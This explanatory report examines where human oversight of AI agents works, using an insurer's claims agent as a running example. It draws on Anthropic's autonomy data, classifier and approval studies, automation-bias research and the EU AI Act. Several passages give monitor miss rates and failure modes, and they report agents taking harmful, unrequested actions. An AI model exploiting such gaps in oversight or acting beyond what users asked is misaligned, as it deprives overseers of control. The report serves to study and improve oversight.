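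She classifies the other 15 serious incidents inconsistently. Her table for assigning tiers puts them in "forbid", but her analysis of what the framework would have prevented puts them in "notify". These were low-autonomy cases, which by her definition means that a person approved each important action. Approval alone evidently didn't prevent the harm, although the data can't show how often it prevented harm elsewhere.

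### How much autonomy agents have now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare data on how companies actually limit their agents. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents running on its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, though not necessarily by approving each action. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in the sample. These percentages don't show how often a person was involved in the irreversible actions, which is what an insurer would most want to know.

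The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, its labels of "no human involvement" were nearly always correct, but some of its labels of "human involvement" were wrong. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, outside the data that Anthropic can see. The sample also covers only one provider and mixes real work with tests, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying conversations.

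The low share of irreversible actions may not carry over to insurance. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. Agents that make many calls also count more heavily in the sample. Anthropic counts an e-mail to a customer as irreversible. If the insurer's agent takes 20 steps per claim and ends each claim with a letter, 5% of its actions are irreversible by that definition, six times the share in the study. Anthropic also had to analyse each call on its own, so it could not detect harm that builds up over several calls.

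Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks tend to do more harm when they fail, one would expect the opposite based on stakes alone. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. This is plausible, but the interruption rates don't show whether users stopped the right actions, and Anthropic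 sells the agents that such a requirement would slow down.

### Autonomy earned by a track record

Users can give Claude Code more autonomy whenever they feel confident enough. Bengio and colleagues recommend basing such changes on measured performance, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". An AI claims agent might start with a clerk approving every decision, then be allowed to pay small claims alone once enough of its decisions have been correct.

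A good record is stronger evidence the longer it is, by the same arithmetic as for random audits. An insurer that finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 cases.

| True error rate | Chance of 300 cases without an error | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 200 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10 |
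| 0.01% | 97% | 1 |

An agent that is wrong on 2% of claims would almost certainly have made an error in 300 cases, but a record of 300 correct cases hardly distinguishes an agent that makes 10 errors a month from one that makes one. If one of those errors could ruin a customer or the insurer, the record does not justify letting the agent act alone. The evidence required should grow with the stakes. The insurer needs the 2,400 error-free cases calculated earlier before it stops reviewing claims where an error costs $10,000, but only about 480 where an error costs $2,000 and about 50 where it costs $200.

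An auditor has to check the 300 cases carefully rather than rely on an absence of complaints. If the auditor misses half of the errors, finding none only shows that the error rate is below about 2%. While clerks still approve decisions, the insurer must also judge the agent by its proposals before the clerks corrected them.

Demanding a perfect record can hold back a good agent. An agent that is wrong once in a thousand cases would fail the 300-case test 26% of the time. The insurer could instead test the agent on about 475 cases and allow one error. This would give the same assurance that the error rate is below 1%, and the good agent would pass 92% of the time. The insurer should not repeat the test until the agent passes, because an agent with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

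An agent's record applies only to the kinds of claims it covers. Three hundred correct decisions about cracked phones are almost no evidence that the agent can handle house fires. Wider autonomy can also change the claims people submit. Once fraudsters learn that the agent pays claims below $500 without a clerk, they will send more claims for $499, and the old record will overstate how well the agent handles them. The insurer should therefore keep auditing after it relaxes approvals, and reduce the agent's autonomy again if the results worsen.

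An updated model needs new evidence because it may fail on cases that the old one got right. The insurer can save some work by running the new version on the 300 audited claims and comparing its decisions with the known answers. If it gets all of them right, the 1% limit also applies to it, provided that the claims still resemble current ones and nobody used them to adjust the new version. Ghanem goes further and would have the accountable person decide on every change of model.

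### Singapore's two sets of recommendations

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that agents should earn their autonomy. It gives ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight. The Consensus grew out of a conference in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets research priorities and is explicitly not a policy document.

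IMDA's framework is official guidance for organisations that use agents. IMDA launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It tells organisations to assess what harm an agent could do before they deploy it, restrict its tools and permissions, and introduce it gradually. A person should approve its high-stakes or irreversible actions.

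The two documents agree that people can't supervise every action, and that whether an action needs approval should depend on its stakes and reversibility. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two separate bodies, because IMDA had a seat on the Consensus's steering committee and its staff helped coordinate the writing. Bengio and colleagues also cite IMDA's four reasons for requiring approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and user-set boundaries.

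Bengio and colleagues see good performance as grounds for requiring fewer approvals, while IMDA, as Computer Weekly reports, warns that people tend to "over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past". An insurer can follow both if it bases any reduction in approvals on audit results rather than its clerks' growing confidence in the system. IMDA also recommends regular audits of the human oversight itself to check that it still works.

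The principle of earned autonomy does not specify how many successful cases an agent needs or who should count them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance has not kept up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

### Who sets the limits

The people who classify an action often have an interest in the result. An insurer saves money on wrongful refusals, so it may rate their harm as minor and let its agent refuse claims alone. A low rating can remove a protection, as when Boeing's assessment of MCAS helped to justify relying on one sensor. Ghanem would give the decision to a named person outside the team that builds or runs the models, but that person would still work for the insurer. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates of autonomy from an outside body. The insurer could also ask a customers' representative to rate the harm from refusals.

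Outside raters would still disagree about some cases. In Bahidika's pilot, the tiers that resulted from separate annotators' ratings showed only moderate to substantial agreement, with scores between 0.58 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. When two raters disagree about a serious action, the insurer can use the stricter tier until it has better evidence.

Limits also slow AI systems down, and sometimes the delay does harm. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems searched for and repaired software flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody knew about. Requiring a person to approve each step would have slowed this work for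 little benefit, because a faulty patch in a competition harms nobody. The result supports loose limits where people can test and undo the work, but it is not evidence for letting an agent refuse fire claims.

Commercial pressure may be harder to deal with than either of these problems, because it pushes people to remove limits that were sensible when they were set. A rival that pays claims within minutes will attract customers, and each approval that the insurer removes visibly saves money. Suppose approvals cost $10,000 a month and prevent the $300 million loss from the earlier example, which would otherwise have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each month. The approvals are well worth their cost, but a manager who abolished them would have an 89% chance of seeing no such loss in ten years, and would then appear to have saved $1.2 million.

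Ghanem responds by recording who approved each widening of an envelope. This makes careless changes riskier for the people who make them, but it may not deter a manager who expects to leave before anything goes wrong. The insurer could also let each widening expire after a year unless someone renews it with new audit results, so that keeping a wide limit would take as much evidence as introducing it.

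## Where human judgement belongs

The common argument that a person should approve irreversible actions assumes that the person will notice when an action is wrong. Suppose the insurer's agent again wants to delete 5,000 apparent duplicate records, and there is a 10% chance that the deletion is a mistake, which would cost $50,000. Without a check, the average loss is $5,000. An approver who notices 90% of wrong deletions reduces that average by $4,500. Saving a copy of the records first would reduce it by the same amount if the copy limits the loss from a wrong deletion to $5,000. An approver who notices only 14% reduces it by $700, and the approval may make the insurer feel safe enough to skip the copy.

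### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people notice a dangerous command when an AI agent asks them to approve it. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

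Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier that decides whether to allow each command stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped another 137, so stopping every command that either one flagged would have caught 943, or 89.6%. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. Even that would have been a small gain, because a check that misses 86% of errors adds little even when it is independent.

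The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for people in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result when it made automatic approval the default for most of its plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers instead of following the same people as they tired. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for this test.

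Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused some of the 52 actions and people had flagged the others later, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

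This classifier runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. An insurer could reasonably use both stages for routine actions and the fast filter alone for the few actions it can't undo.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up code changes doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite a project's history. Users know what they meant, so they are well placed to say whether they agreed to an action if the agent asks them clearly.

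Data from real use also favour the classifier, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

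Both reports still recommend that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). This advice is consistent with the test if people review a few important changes more carefully than the testers read each of dozens of requests. Neither report measured whether they do.

### Over-trust in a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. The effort of correcting the machine is part of the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. If the insurer's clerks can approve a claim with one click but must write a paragraph to stop it, the form encourages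 them to approve.

Experts are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The readings had no consequences for patients, and real screening systems are wrong far less often, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in practice.

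A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined the same kinds of scans with and without AI prompts. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Clerks who read only what an agent flags could likewise miss the errors it doesn't flag.

Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem therefore lies partly in how people take advice, and a respected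 senior clerk could cause it too.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. This suggests that Anthropic's testers may have been less attentive than engineers protecting their own systems. Experts can still show the bias, though, as the radiologists did on a familiar task.

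### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Clerks who read the agent's decision before making their own may not judge independently. Asking them to record their own decision first should prevent this, but in experiments it has helped less than one might hope.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each pictured meal. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only on request. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

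| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong answer | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without any AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a forced wait. Across all questions, participants using these designs were no more accurate than those shown the suggestion at once. Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs in which they were most easily misled.

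A later experiment measured people's first and final judgements separately. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge invented criminal cases with advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But once the people who judged first had seen the advice and could change their verdict, only 43.2% were right. This was not significantly different from the 34.2% of the other group who were right when confirming or changing the advice. Seeing the advice first helped when it was right. In that group, 63.2% judged both such cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

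In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. Answering first took no more time. The radiologists anchored very little on the AI's answer for critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests that experts may think more independently when the stakes are high.

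These results suggest that an insurer should keep the clerk's first answer as a separate vote. Much of the benefit may disappear if clerks revise their answers after seeing the agent's decision. The system can compare the two answers and send any disagreement to someone who has seen neither. Because the agent is right on 98% of claims, this method would produce many needless disagreements if clerks used it on every claim. It is better suited to the largest claims, where an extra investigation costs little compared with an error.

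### Loss of skill

Relying on a machine may also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. According to The Hospitalist, every doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

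The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The two groups of patients may have differed, or something else may have changed over the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). However, an editorial about a different study of colonoscopy, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a "reassuring signal". Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but its size is unknown.

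Ghanem cites a related problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s. As a machine becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, so they get less practice, and the cases left to them are harder. A clerk who reviews 500 claims a month sees about ten errors if the agent is wrong on 2% of them, but only one every two months if it is wrong on 0.1%. Ghanem recommends having people regularly work without the machine and planting errors to keep reviewers alert.

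The insurer could plant ten errors a month in each clerk's queue and block them in the payment system so that none reaches a customer. Ten clerks would then receive 100 planted errors a month, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The insurer can also look for clerks who never object. If the agent is wrong on 2% of claims, the chance that 500 claims contain no error is about one in 24,000, so a clerk who approves all 500 is almost certainly missing errors.

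### Where people can intervene

The number and kind of decisions people face affect how much attention they can give each one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its single permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since most single requests are harmless and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Frequent requests also lead people to avoid them. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

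A person can contribute at seven points in the insurer's process, each with its own requirements.

| Place | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Days, before the agent uses a rule | The policy, the law and what the insurer promised customers | To change the rule |
| Setting limits | Days, then a yearly review | Audited error rates and the worst credible loss | To widen or narrow what the agent may do |
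| Judging a plan | Minutes to hours, before the first action | The intended steps, with the irreversible ones marked | To change the plan, and to stop it later |
| Resolving a disagreement | As long as the customer can safely wait | The original evidence, before either answer | To decide the claim and order new evidence |
| Commit point | More than a competent review takes | The exact action, its effects and the agent's uncertainty | To refuse or delay the action |
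| Audit | Soon enough to limit repeated harm | Full records of randomly chosen claims | To suspend a faulty rule |
| Appeal | Before the customer's loss becomes permanent | The reason for the refusal and the customer's evidence | To reverse the decision and report the rule behind it |

People have the most influence per hour when they write the specification. In the storm example, the mistaken 30-day limit caused 100 wrong refusals a month. Someone who spent a day comparing the instructions with the policy could have prevented all of them. Reviewing each of the month's 2,000 refusals for 15 minutes would take clerks 500 hours, and they would still approve the wrong refusals if they relied on the same instructions. Writing the specification is also hard for a machine to take over, because someone has to decide what the insurer owes its customers. Ghanem argues that this decision belongs to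 whoever the process is for, even though that person can be wrong.

Setting limits has a similar effect, because one decision covers thousands of actions. A limit reduces the damage when people miss an error, but it doesn't help them recognise errors.

Reviewing a plan falls between setting general rules and approving single actions. In one Claude Code mode, the agent shows its whole plan before it starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that this moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want it most. After a hailstorm, the insurer's agent could propose how to handle all 800 new claims, including which ones it would pay without an inspection. A manager might spot that the plan treats every older roof as poorly maintained. But reviewing the plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out, such as misreading an estimate,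 so later checks remain necessary.

A person who resolves disagreements between agents has a clear question to answer and knows that something is wrong. Under the earlier assumptions, two agents disagree on only 274 of 10,000 claims. Even so, the person's judgement shouldn't automatically prevail. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial shows that the final human decision can be worse than the machine's, though it used only six cases and didn't establish why access failed to help. People are most useful here when they can get evidence that the agents lack, for instance by calling the customer or inspecting the roof.

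Approval at the commit point is worthwhile when the action could do serious harm and the reviewer has enough time. At 15 minutes a claim, a clerk with 130 working hours a month can review 520 claims. The insurer would need 20 clerks to approve all 10,000, but two could cover the 1,000 largest. If it assigned two clerks to all 10,000, each claim would get about a minute and a half, and the approvals would provide little protection. Time pressure also makes people rely more on the AI's answer, according to research that *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites.

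Audits and appeals come too late to prevent the first error, but they can stop it from recurring. An auditor doesn't have to keep up with the agent and can spend an hour on a difficult claim. Someone who hears an appeal gets information from the customer that no earlier check had. Both need the authority to suspend a rule as much as the ability to correct a single claim, as the Robodebt scheme showed.

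Ghanem divides this work among three people, who need different skills. An operator approves single actions and must know the task well enough to do it alone. A supervisor watches the whole process, adjusts limits within the company's policy and can halt the system. An accountable owner decides the purpose of the process, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. A company confuses the operator's role with the owner's if it asks a junior clerk to approve each claim and then blames the clerk for a faulty rule.

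### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that watched for American nuclear missiles. The satellite warning system reported one launch, then four more. A land-based missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need part of that time to decide whether to strike back. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

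Petrov based his judgement partly on information from outside the warning system. Ground radar, an independent source, had not detected anything. He also knew that the warning system was new, and he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles. That expectation came from knowledge that the software did not use.

His scepticism also made statistical sense. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night was one in 100,000, that the system would certainly detect it, and that it raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. Political tension made an attack more likely in 1983 than in calmer years, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is very rare.

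Petrov's case supports requiring human judgement before an irreversible action, but it is weak evidence that people will usually judge correctly. People remember Petrov because he was right. Another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine, and Petrov later said he had not been certain. He also had no authority to launch, and his superiors could have rejected a warning, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war.

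People can't design a good decision in a few minutes, so most of the useful judgement has to come earlier. Planners can require confirmation from a different kind of sensor, give officers permission to doubt the machine, and decide in advance that an unconfirmed alarm never triggers an attack. They can also make waiting safer, for example by keeping submarines that would survive a first strike, so that the country doesn't have to launch its missiles before it knows whether a warning is real. No arrangement removes the risk completely when waiting could be disastrous, but a machine set to launch automatically would have done so in 1983, when reflected sunlight caused a false alarm.

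### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight for some AI systems but doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers build some of them into the product and leave others to the organisation that uses it.

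The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and recognise when it behaves abnormally. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system safely. Article 14 refers explicitly to automation bias and requires systems to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of it. The trial with 44 trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not prevent this bias. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

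Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

When two people check a face recognition match, the benefit of the second person depends on how independently they judge it. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. If both look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high similarity score, the figure could be close to 30%. The reviewers would be more independent if each compared the faces before seeing the score or the other's answer.

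These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

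Article 14 would probably not cover the insurer's agent, even after those dates. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not decisions on property claims. An insurer that relied only on the list could therefore handle a family's fire claim without the oversight required for setting a health insurance premium. EU data protection law partly fills this gap. It generally lets people contest a significant decision that was fully automated and ask for a person to review it.

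### The insurer's completed process

The insurer can now combine its checks, limits and human reviews. It sorts claims by how much an error would harm whoever bears it, so a $300 claim belongs with the larger ones if refusing it would leave a family without heating. The autonomy levels come from Ghanem's scale.

| Type of claim or action | Check | Permitted autonomy | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
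| Claim where an error costs about $200 | A program compares dates and sums, and auditors sample payments and refusals separately | Level 3: the agent decides within preset limits | Auditors look for faulty rules and unequal error rates, and a clerk decides appeals |
| Emergency roof cover | A program checks the policy and weather record, with limits of $500 per payment and $5,000 a day | Level 3 | A manager on call decides whether to renew the budget |
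| Clear claim where an error costs about $2,000 | A model from another vendor agrees, and audits show an error rate below 0.625% | Level 3 | Auditors confirm that the error rate stays below the limit |
| Doubtful claim where an error costs about $2,000 | A clerk examines the original evidence | Level 2: the agent acts after approval | The clerk decides, and can ask for more evidence |
| Claim where an error costs $10,000 or more | Two clerks judge separately before seeing the agent's decision | Level 2 | A senior clerk settles any disagreement |
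| Refusal for suspected fraud | An inspection or documents from an outside source | Level 1: the agent only advises | An investigator decides |
| Permanent deletion of records | A saved copy and a 30-day holding period | Level 2 | A data manager confirms the deletion, or the system restores the records |
| New rule, wider limit or new model | Comparison with the policy and a trial on claims with known answers | The agent may only draft or test a change | An accountable manager outside the claims department decides |

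Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 middle-sized claims are clear and the other 1,000 are doubtful, and the agent is wrong on 0.5% of the clear claims and 5% of the doubtful ones. Clerks read each doubtful claim once and each of the 1,000 largest claims twice, which makes 3,000 readings a month. At $10 each, the readings cost $30,000, compared with $100,000 for reading every claim once. Audits, appeals and fraud investigations cost extra.

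If clerks catch 80% of errors, independently of each other, the monthly loss from errors falls from $344,000 to about $72,000. Of that, $24,000 comes from 120 small errors that no clerk sees beforehand, although the program and appeals should correct some of them. If the clerks catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss is about $280,000. The table would be the same in both cases, so the insurer has to keep testing its clerks with planted errors. If their catch rate stays low, it should give them fewer claims and more time, or replace their approval with a check that works better.
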